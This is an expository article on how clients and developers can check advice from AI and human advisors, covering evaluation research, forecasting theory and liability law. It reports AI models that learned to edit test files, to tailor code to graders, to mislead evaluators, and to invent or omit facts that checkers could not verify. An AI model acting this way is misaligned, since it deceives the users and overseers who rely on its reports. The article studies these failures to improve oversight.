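As a comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded answers only for being correct, and programs only for passing every available test. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and these models misled evaluators much less often than models trained on the original rewards. Evaluators became better calibrated about the programs, but they generally found the arguments about the stories unconvincing and often said they were unsure. A client could therefore reject good advice from a model trained this way, because its training didn't reward clear explanations.

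The tests also have to be thorough. The original reward for programs did not involve human approval either, but it depended on only the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. A model trained with that reward mainly became more convincing, while rewarding programs for passing all the tests made the model more accurate.

A model may also interfere with the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models by rewarding them for programs that passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the models' code changed with their beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style. The effect grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. With automatic tests, a model doesn't need to persuade a rater, but it can still learn to satisfy the test without solving the user's problem.

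### Training explanations that people can check

Another approach is to reward explanations that help a reader catch mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover was rewarded either for correct solutions that the verifier accepted (the "helpful" role) or for incorrect solutions that fooled it (the "sneaky" role). The researchers repeated the process, so the verifier kept learning from the incorrect solutions that had fooled it.

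The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Although the training used only the small verifier and no human readers, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Because the same training produced both provers, a client who doesn't know which kind of advisor she has can't rely on how clear a solution looks.

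*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained explanations with the help of a simulator that had been trained on people's decisions. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and without help they did little better than chance. Five other kinds of explanation raised accuracy on human-written texts to 60–63%, but none brought it above 50% on AI-written ones. The new explanations raised accuracy on human-written texts to 67%, and their advantage over the other kinds was larger on AI-written texts. Training the simulator on language models' decisions instead of people's worked less well.

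Under RLHF, a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer can raise the reward, but it would lower the reward if the reward depended on whether readers decide correctly.

### Which advice can be scored this way

All of these methods need questions whose answers the developer can score without trusting the explanation. Many programming and mathematics problems qualify, as do calculations such as working out which of two funds leaves an investor with more money after fees. Developers can also use medical cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, and forecasts of events that have already happened, as long as the model has not seen the outcome.

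Legal advice is only partly suited to training for correctness. A developer could automatically penalise invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and could use past rulings to help train a model to predict whether a court will reopen a settled lawsuit. But courts rule only on the motions that people file, so the rulings provide little evidence about people who were advised not to file and might have won.

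Records are even less useful for detecting overtreatment, because a healthy filled tooth doesn't show whether the filling was necessary. A model trained on dental records would learn which teeth dentists fill, including teeth that didn't need filling. To train it to recognise unnecessary fillings, a developer would need independent dentists to examine the X-rays, and the reward would again depend on how well those dentists can judge.

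## How long it takes to find out that advice was wrong

A developer who wants to reward a model for correct answers has to find out which answers were correct, and so does a client who wants to judge an advisor by its record instead of its explanations. Both have to wait through the verification delay, which is the time between receiving advice and learning whether it was correct. The table gives rough delays for six kinds of advice.

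| Advice | Usual delay | What the client may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A proof written for a computer to check | Minutes to days | Whether it proves the theorem she cares about |
| A program | Seconds for a test, years for a rare fault | Whether it works in cases nobody has tried |
| A bet | Hours or days | Whether the tipster was skilled or lucky |
| A legal filing | Weeks to years | Whether a different filing would have done better |
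| A medical treatment | Days to years | Whether she would have recovered anyway |
| A pension plan | Decades | How much of the result was luck |

Dela Torre found out within weeks that the advice was wrong, when the court refused to reopen her case. Some clients never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it, and that many questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

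### A proof that did not have to persuade anyone

Delays are shortest for work that a computer can check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months.

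The communities that develop and use Lean certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to find the argument convincing. False proofs almost never pass, so a pass is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to make sure Lean checked the intended theorem, but they can do that without following the proof.

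Very little advice can take this form. No program can settle in advance how a judge will read a signed release.

### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about an advisor when they find out the correct answer immediately or never. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

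The advisor was a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had been right half the time | Advisor had always been wrong |
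|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended on a question the participant had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended on the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. The percentages for the third experiment are the shares of participants who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain about.

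People who received feedback learned to distrust the bad advisor. Without feedback, people did not rely on it detectably less than on the good one, even after it gave four wrong answers in a row. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad advisor.

Feedback also made participants more likely to follow a good advisor's mistakes. After the advisor had been right four times, 67% of participants who had received feedback followed it to a wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Those who received feedback had good reason to trust the advisor more, but four correct answers are weak evidence that the fifth will be correct.

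Participants without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with its correct claims and 48% of those who disagreed with its false ones. Yet the people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

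Even people who concluded that the advisor was unreliable often followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its last answer. They thought it was about equally likely that the advisor was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

Across all four experiments, arguing for the right answer made the AI more persuasive mainly with people who already knew that answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the gain at about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer. They estimate a gain of only about 1 point among people who had been 50% confident, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure.

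### The same conversations with a human advisor

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. In the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50%.

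A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the human advisors were not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, whether or not they understood it, and some defended correct answers with nonsense, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Explanations like this may have made people trust them less even when they were right, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than a lawyer or a doctor.

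Because the humans argued poorly, their success at persuading people was better evidence that they were right than GPT-5's was. In the last conversation, the humans persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 2. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a ratio of about 1.2. Sceptics would expect this pattern if a fluent advisor can argue almost equally well for anything, but the difference between humans and AI was not statistically significant.

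All of this took place in a single session, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year has far more conversations to learn from, but rarely gets reliable feedback after each one on whether the advice was right.

### How many results a client needs

Advisors who are always right and advisors who are always wrong are easy to tell apart. Real advisors differ by much less. Suppose a client wants to distinguish an advisor who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions from one who tosses a coin. She sets a pass mark that a coin-tosser has only a 5% chance of reaching, and she wants the better advisor to have an 80% chance of reaching it. The number of cases she needs is

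$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

In the normal distribution, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck there is in a single case. The pass mark is about 86 correct answers out of 150.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how good the advisor is. It takes about 37 cases to tell an advisor who is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, but more than 600 if the advisor is right 55% of the time. Telling a chatbot that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes about 180 cases.

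A bettor who follows ten tips a week can collect 150 results in four months, but a client who checks one piece of advice a week needs almost three years. By then the developer has probably replaced the model. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to switch to GPT-5, which flattered people much less.

Suppose a pension advisor's funds beat the market by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. By the same standard, the client would need about 155 years of results to distinguish this advisor from one with no skill.

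Short records are especially misleading when the client picks the advisor because of the record. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 advisors are skilled and right 60% of the time, while the other 900 guess and are right half the time. After five predictions each, about eight of the skilled advisors and 28 of the guessers will have perfect records. A client who hires someone with a perfect record therefore has only about a 22% chance of getting a skilled advisor.

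Even after 150 cases, about 45 of the guessers will reach the pass mark, along with about 80 of the skilled advisors, so more than a third of those who pass will have no skill.

### Paying for predictions of coin flips

People pay for advice backed by a record of this length, even when they know that skill is impossible. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped in each round. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one round. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it free after the flip.

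The researchers had predicted "heads" in half of the first-round envelopes and "tails" in the other half, then split each half the same way for the second round, and so on. Some students were certain to see a run of correct predictions, however the coins landed. After four rounds, 23 students had seen four correct predictions in a row.

Excluding the 55 students who bought the first prediction, before seeing any results, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct paid for the second. Among those who had seen four correct predictions in a row, 43% paid for the fifth. Only 1–4% of those who had seen a mixture of right and wrong predictions paid. Most buyers then followed the prediction in the envelope when they bet.

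This apparently irrational behavior may come partly from suspicion. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters have some trick for knowing the result. Four correct predictions have a 1 in 16 chance of happening by luck, so by Bayes' rule she should raise her estimate to about 14% after seeing them. A winning bet returned twice the stake, so paying 10 tokens for the next prediction would be worthwhile if she planned to bet more than about 72. Students in Singapore started with 300.

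A follow-up experiment with 750 students, reported in *When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024), tested this by explaining the trick to some of them with a diagram of how the researchers had divided the predictions. Among students who had seen four correct predictions, 36% of those who didn't get the explanation paid for the next prediction, compared with 16% of those who did. After three correct predictions, the explanation almost entirely removed the effect of the streak.

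The explanation worked less well when the 10 points went to a charity instead of the experimenters. After four correct predictions, 90% of students who had not seen the diagram donated to see the next prediction, as did 46% of those who had. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people felt a good deed would keep their luck going. Some may have donated because they liked the charity, but students who saw a mix of correct and incorrect predictions donated much less often. Only 44 students in the experiment saw four correct predictions, and they were divided among four groups, so these percentages are rough.

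A client who hears of an advisor's successes is in the same position as the students who did not see the diagram. To judge the record, she needs to know how many other advisors there were and how their predictions turned out.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A client with plenty of results must still decide what counts as a good record. This is harder when the advice is a probability, because one dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong. The usual test is calibration, which requires rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast was 70%. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

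A forecaster can make his stated probabilities match how often it rains by correcting his past errors, even if his forecasts contain no information about tomorrow's weather. Suppose it has rained on 43% of the days when he said 40%, and on 47% of the days when he said 50%. His "40%" has been too low and his "50%" too high, so he picks one of the two at random for tomorrow. Rain will make his record worse if he picked 40% and better if he picked 50%, and a dry day will do the opposite. If he picks each with the right probability, the errors cancel out over time.

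Other tests share this weakness with calibration. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes a more general theorem that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. It covers every test that uses only a person's forecasts and the outcomes. If a real expert is likely to pass such a test however the world works, someone who knows nothing can find a strategy that is also likely to pass.

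Game theory explains this by treating the test as a game in which nature chooses how events come about and the forecaster chooses what to predict. If he knew nature's choice, he could report the true probabilities and would probably pass, since the test is fair to experts. The minimax theorem then implies that he can do about as well without knowing nature's choice, as long as he randomizes his forecasts in the right way. Olszewski notes in *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015), a survey of these results, that the forecaster needs to know only the test.

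Records can still be useful, because the theorems apply only to tests that an honest expert can pass even when events are unpredictable. A bettor can use a stricter test, which is whether a tipster makes money at the bookmaker's odds. In a sport that nobody can predict, an honest expert would fail this test along with an ignorant one, but neither could help the bettor.

A tester can also require a forecaster to state in advance what he would predict after every possible sequence of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, use this requirement to construct a test that real experts pass and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. No person could write out all these predictions for the weather, but a saved copy of an AI model comes close to providing them, because the tester can ask it for a forecast after any sequence of events. However, if the tester has only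 a finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant forecaster can still make failure unlikely under all of them.

Another approach is to compare forecasters. The test in Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) checks whether each one is calibrated given what the others said. For example, if one forecaster says 70% and another says 40% on the same hundred days, it can't rain on both 70 and 40 of those days, so at least one will fail. A real expert is certain to pass whatever the others do, while false experts fail in all but a small set of cases.

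### Asking the forecaster to bet

A client could also offer the advisor a bet and see whether he accepts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) analyses a contract in which the advisor receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. If expertise only means knowing more at the start, no contract screens out charlatans, because they will accept any contract that every real expert would accept. That result changes if expertise means knowing how to find out more.

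Suppose a new treatment will either succeed or fail. One theory gives it a 75% chance of success and another gives it 25%. A specialist can run a pilot study that points to the correct theory 75% of the time. A contract pays an advisor 450 dollars to name one outcome, with a penalty of 1,000 dollars if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who has no idea which theory is right will pay the penalty half the time, so he expects to lose 50 dollars and should refuse the contract. A specialist who starts out equally unsure can run the study first and name the outcome it suggests is less likely. She will pay the penalty 37.5% of the time, so she expects to gain 75 dollars, minus the cost of the study.

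A charlatan who believes that failure is very unlikely will still accept the contract, because he expects to profit. The client must then wait for the result to find out that the advisor was a charlatan. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all real experts can exclude every charlatan, whatever he believes.

### Advice that is tested only if someone follows it

Sometimes advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If an advisor warns investors against a start-up and nobody funds it, the investors never learn whether it would have succeeded. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give this example and show that this lack of feedback tempts advisors who care about their reputation to recommend against acting.

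For example, suppose investors give a start-up a 30% chance of success. They think their advisor is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time), and she doesn't know which she is either. Her analysis points to success, which raises her estimate from 30% to 56%.

If she recommends the start-up, the investors fund it and see whether it succeeds. They will then think she is 60% likely to be good if it succeeds and 20% likely if it fails, which averages 42.5% given her estimate of its chances. If she advises against it, they never find out whether it would have succeeded. Her advice fits what they already expected, so if they take her at her word, they will think she is 55% likely to be good. She therefore protects her reputation by advising against a start-up that she thinks will probably succeed.

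Investors who understand this will stop learning anything from her advice. Camara and Dupuis also find that a better reputation can make the problem worse. A famous advisor's warning may stop everyone from investing, while some people will ignore a lesser-known advisor's warning and find out whether it was right. Competing advisors and public reviews should help, because they give investors other ways to find out.

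Dela Torre's lawyer gave her this kind of advice, and a court tested it only because she ignored it. Advice to act can also be hard to test, as with the unnecessary fillings in Zurich. If a chatbot mostly gives advice that nobody can test after following it, its record will look better than it should.

### Spot checks

A client who can't wait for results can pay to check some of the answers now. An advisor that is wrong 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 checks without a mistake. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 checks without a mistake.

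Someone checking a sample of an AI advisor's answers has to choose them at random. Checking only what is easy to look up, such as whether a cited case exists, will show how often the advisor invents cases but not how often it misreads them.

Choosing what to check matters even more when the advisor knows that checks are possible. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play a game in which one describes something, such as a job applicant or a used car, and another tries to work out the truth. The second model can verify some claims, but each check costs money and its budget is limited. The first model incurs a penalty for lying about facts that the second can reliably check.

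In one illustration, an AI agent submits an insurance claim that includes a genuine laboratory test but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The agent screening the claim checks part of it and notices the missing risk factors, but misinterprets their absence and judges the claim too favourably. Across the tournaments, the models switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting information depending on what checking was possible. Models that were good at persuading were often worse at seeing through persuasion, so a client can't assume that a chatbot that argues well will also be good at checking claims.

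Cheaper checking does not always benefit the client. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who posts his prices and then recommends a treatment, after which the client can pay for information about whether she needs it. If checking is free, the expert can charge as much as the treatment is worth to her, because she will confirm that she needs it and then pay, so she gains nothing. If checking is too expensive, she sometimes refuses treatment she needs, and again gains nothing. When the cost of checking is between these extremes, the expert has to lower the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worth her while, so she keeps part of the benefit.

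In Kim's model, some cheating has to continue at these intermediate costs, because a client who was sure of the expert's honesty would stop checking. The results about prices depend on the expert having no competitors. But the link between trust and checking probably holds for chatbots too, since people who trust a chatbot have less reason to check its answers.

### Second opinions from another AI

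The easiest check is to ask another chatbot. This helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the second is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, this falls to about 88%.

AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

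*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that a model grading other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it. An AI checker may therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

Disagreement between two chatbots is more useful than agreement. In the example with shared mistakes, agreement raises the chance that the first chatbot is right from 80% to 88%, but disagreement lowers it to 50%. The client spends a few cents to learn which of her questions are worth taking to a lawyer or doctor.

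## Whether liability can make up for what the explanation does not show

A client who can't check an answer can ask what the advisor will pay if it is wrong. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, would make up her loss. It might also help her find a competent advisor, because a promise to pay for failures costs an advisor more if he fails often.

Suppose a good advisor fails 5% of his clients and a poor one fails 30%. A promise to pay $10,000 for every failure costs the good advisor an average of $500 per client and the poor one $3,000. If clients will pay $1,000 extra for the promise, only the good advisor gains by making it. The poor advisor can use AI to write his explanations, but that won't reduce what the promise costs him unless the AI also makes him fail less often.

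### What a client can infer from a warranty

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different argument. His model has a single seller, who knows how often he fails, and a risk-averse buyer, who doesn't. A full warranty pays the buyer the whole difference between success and failure, so she no longer cares how competent the seller is. It also creates the most value for the two together, because a seller with many customers can bear the risk more easily than she can.

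The seller can therefore charge the most the buyer would pay for the service with a full warranty. If he offers a smaller warranty, he must expect to earn more from it, and the extra can only come at her expense. She concludes that he fails often and refuses the offer. Good and bad sellers both end up offering full warranties, so the buyer learns nothing about competence, but she doesn't need to. In a 1977 model by Michael Spence, by contrast, better firms offer larger warranties, so buyers can tell the firms apart, but only if they know how warranties relate to quality in that market.

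Both arguments depend on a failure that buyer and seller can observe afterwards. Grossman's examples are a car that breaks down, an illness that returns and a lost lawsuit. But a lost lawsuit doesn't prove the advice was bad, since a lawyer can lose a case that was worth bringing. A lawyer who charges less when he loses is therefore partly insuring his client against bad luck. Overtreatment is harder to cover with liability, because an unnecessary filling works and the patient has no failure to report.

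Some AI companies already offer a warranty of this kind. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI produced. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement. A customer can easily show that she has been sued for copyright infringement, but it would be much harder to show that a chatbot's advice about a pension was wrong. Microsoft's promise doesn't cover wrong advice.

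### How large the promise has to be

*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) calculates when a promise to pay for failures can work. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and is writing a book on the subject. He chose plausible values for most of the model's numbers instead of estimating them from data, so they are better for illustrating the problem than for measuring it.

Let *v* be the client's loss, θ the chance that she can prove the failure, and *L* the payment that the advisor promises. The promise compensates her in full and is believable only if

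$$\frac{v}{\theta} \le L \le \min(K, \; m v)$$

where *K* is the most the advisor can pay and *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. There are therefore three limits, one on the left and two on the right.

The left side allows for failures that the client can't prove. If she loses 100,000 dollars and has an 85% chance of proving the failure, the promised payment has to be about 118,000 dollars, because she collects nothing in the other 15% of cases.

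Mistakes that AI models share raise this figure. Suppose the client relies on another AI to find the mistake, that 80% of the advisor's mistakes are of a kind that models share, and that the second AI misses half of those, or 40% of all the mistakes. Her chance of proof falls to 0.85 × 0.6, or 51%, and the promise has to be for about $196,000. Better records of what the chatbot did would not help with mistakes that the second AI can't recognise. Bauer therefore wants regulators to require that the checking AI come from a different provider and have different training data. The problem is smaller when a judge or a human expert does the checking, and it hardly arises when a computer can check the answer by fixed rules.

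Delay lowers the chance of payment further. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the client discovers the mistake in time to claim, an 85% chance that they can then prove it, and a 90% chance that the advisor can still pay. The chance of payment is then about 54%, so the promise has to be for about 187,000 dollars even if no AI is involved in the checking. For a pension plan, the chance of discovering the mistake in time may be close to zero, because the client may never know how much of the result was luck.

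### What a court will enforce

A promise to pay much more than the loss can look like a penalty, and courts often reduce penalties or refuse to enforce them. The table uses Bauer's central values for a loss of 100,000 (in any currency).

| Where | Most a court would enforce | Enough with an 85% chance of proof? | Enough with a 51% chance of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 100,000 | No | No |
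| Austria | 150,000 | Yes | No |
| England | 300,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, negotiated contracts between businesses | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |

These figures are uncertain. Bauer's range for England runs from 120,000 to 400,000, and a contract that sets a price for each outcome, instead of a payment for breach, may fall outside the English rule entirely. The German figure doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot user, because she accepts the company's standard terms, under which German courts would enforce little more than the loss itself.

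The American row is also less discouraging than it looks. A client who can enforce a $100,000 promise 85% of the time receives $85,000 on average after a failure. That doesn't fully compensate her, but the promise still costs an advisor who fails 30% of his clients six times as much as one who fails 5%. Bauer accepts that such a promise is still somewhat informative.

### What the advisor can pay

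A professional firm can usually promise large payments only because it has insurance. In one of Bauer's examples, a law firm with 20 million in cover handles a matter worth 10 million, so it can promise up to twice the loss. He assumes that without insurance the firm could pay 15% as much, or 3 million, less than a third of the loss.

He argues that insurers are now withdrawing this cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude claims related to generative AI from general business policies. By the spring, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and other large insurers had applied to use these clauses or their own versions, and state regulators had approved most of the applications. Insurers still decide whether to add the exclusion to each policy.

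Bauer looks at 24 combinations of professional work and country, assuming that an AI checker has a 40% chance of missing any mistake of the kind that models share. With insurance, a large enough promise is possible in 12 of the 24. If every policy excludes AI, the number falls to 4, or to 10 if firms can pay 25% of the insured amount themselves instead of 15%. However, the standard clauses excluding AI apply to general business liability, and a client who loses money through bad advice would normally claim on a firm's professional indemnity policy. Bauer cites only one insurer's exclusion for professional policies, written by W.R. Berkley, so his figures are closer to a worst case than to a description of the market. Specialist AI insurance also exists, with cover of roughly 10 to 25 million dollars per risk.

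Insurers have a good reason to be cautious about AI. A chatbot that misreads a statute may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a lawyer who makes the same mistake harms only her own clients. If 10,000 people each lose $10,000, their claims come to $100 million, and a company with $25 million can pay only a quarter of that. Once the claims exceed everything the company owns, further claims cost it nothing, so it has too little reason to prevent its worst mistakes.

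### The EU's new rules on defective products

Clients don't have to rely on an advisor's promises if the law makes the advisor liable anyway. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), even a manufacturer that was not careless must compensate people for harm from a defective product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Rules from 1985 still cover older products, but a chatbot that its developer substantially modifies after that date counts as a new product. Each member state also has to pass its own law, and Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

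The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers free products too, if a company supplies them commercially. But it doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book, for example. A chatbot is therefore a product, but its answers might count as part of it or only as information.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question under the old rules in the 2021 Krone-Verlag case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product, because the advice was not a characteristic of the newspaper.

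An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like the newspaper's advice. A claimant could reply that the chatbot's software generates its advice, whereas a newspaper only prints what someone has written. She could add that the European Parliament and Council wanted manufacturers to remain liable for harm from products they design to be capable of unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems stronger when the answer causes harm directly, for example when it is a command that erases her files, than when she reads it and decides what to do. The courts have not yet settled the question.

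Even if the answer counts as part of the product, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the chatbot is defective. The claimant has to show that the chatbot lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the public may not be entitled to expect a chatbot that never makes mistakes. In credence-goods theory, by contrast, a liable expert must solve the client's problem every time. The good results of liability in laboratory markets may therefore not carry over to this law.

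Some of the new rules do make claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect was likely, though the company can try to rebut this. In Bauer's terms, these rules raise the client's chance of proof. The company can't avoid liability through its terms of service, and a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. However, the company can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

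### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not financial loss on its own. The table shows how this applies to several kinds of wrong advice, assuming the advice counts as part of a defective product.

| Wrong advice | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Take too much of a medicine | Illness, medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Run a command that erases a home computer | Family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
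| Run the same command at work | Business files | No |
| Drop a valid claim for benefits | The benefits | No |
| Choose a fund with higher fees | Part of a pension | No |

Most bad legal and financial advice falls into the last two rows. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive doesn't change this arrangement.

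A client also has to sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a company releases a chatbot in 2027 and it gives a client harmful advice in 2035, she has until 2037 to sue, unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten-year period. If the company has gone bankrupt by then, the member state may compensate her from a special fund, but it doesn't have to set one up.

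### Claims for lost money

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for a broad range of harms. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

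For now, clients in Europe who lose money have to claim under each country's ordinary contract and negligence law. Two cases from outside Europe suggest when such claims succeed.

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Moffatt had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another.

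In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used AI to help produce the report, and an academic noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, which the corrected version left out.

Both mistakes were unusually easy to prove, because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with Air Canada's policy or search for the missing publications. Dela Torre would find it harder to prove that bad advice cost her money, because she would have to show what would have happened if she had kept her lawyer. In any case, Nippon Life is the one suing OpenAI, because it had to respond to her filings.

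American law on chatbots is unsettled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. De Chiara and colleagues consider it unclear whether this protects AI companies, since a chatbot learns from other people's text but generates its own. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the suicide of a 14-year-old user proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The EU makes a similar distinction between software and information, and under both it is unclear where advice falls.

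### Who should pay when a professional uses AI

Clients often receive AI advice through a professional, so the law must make either the professional or the developer pay for mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues model this choice. In their model, the professional decides whether to use an AI's recommendation and whether to spend effort checking it, and the developer decides how much to invest in accuracy. Only the developer can observe this investment.

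Suppose an AI's draft has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would cost a client 20,000 dollars, and a lawyer can find any mistake with 500 dollars' worth of checking. If the lawyer is liable, checking saves her 2,000 dollars on average, so she does it. If the developer is liable instead, she risks only her reputation. But if a mistake would cost her 6,000 dollars in lost business, checking saves her 600 dollars on average, so she still does it.

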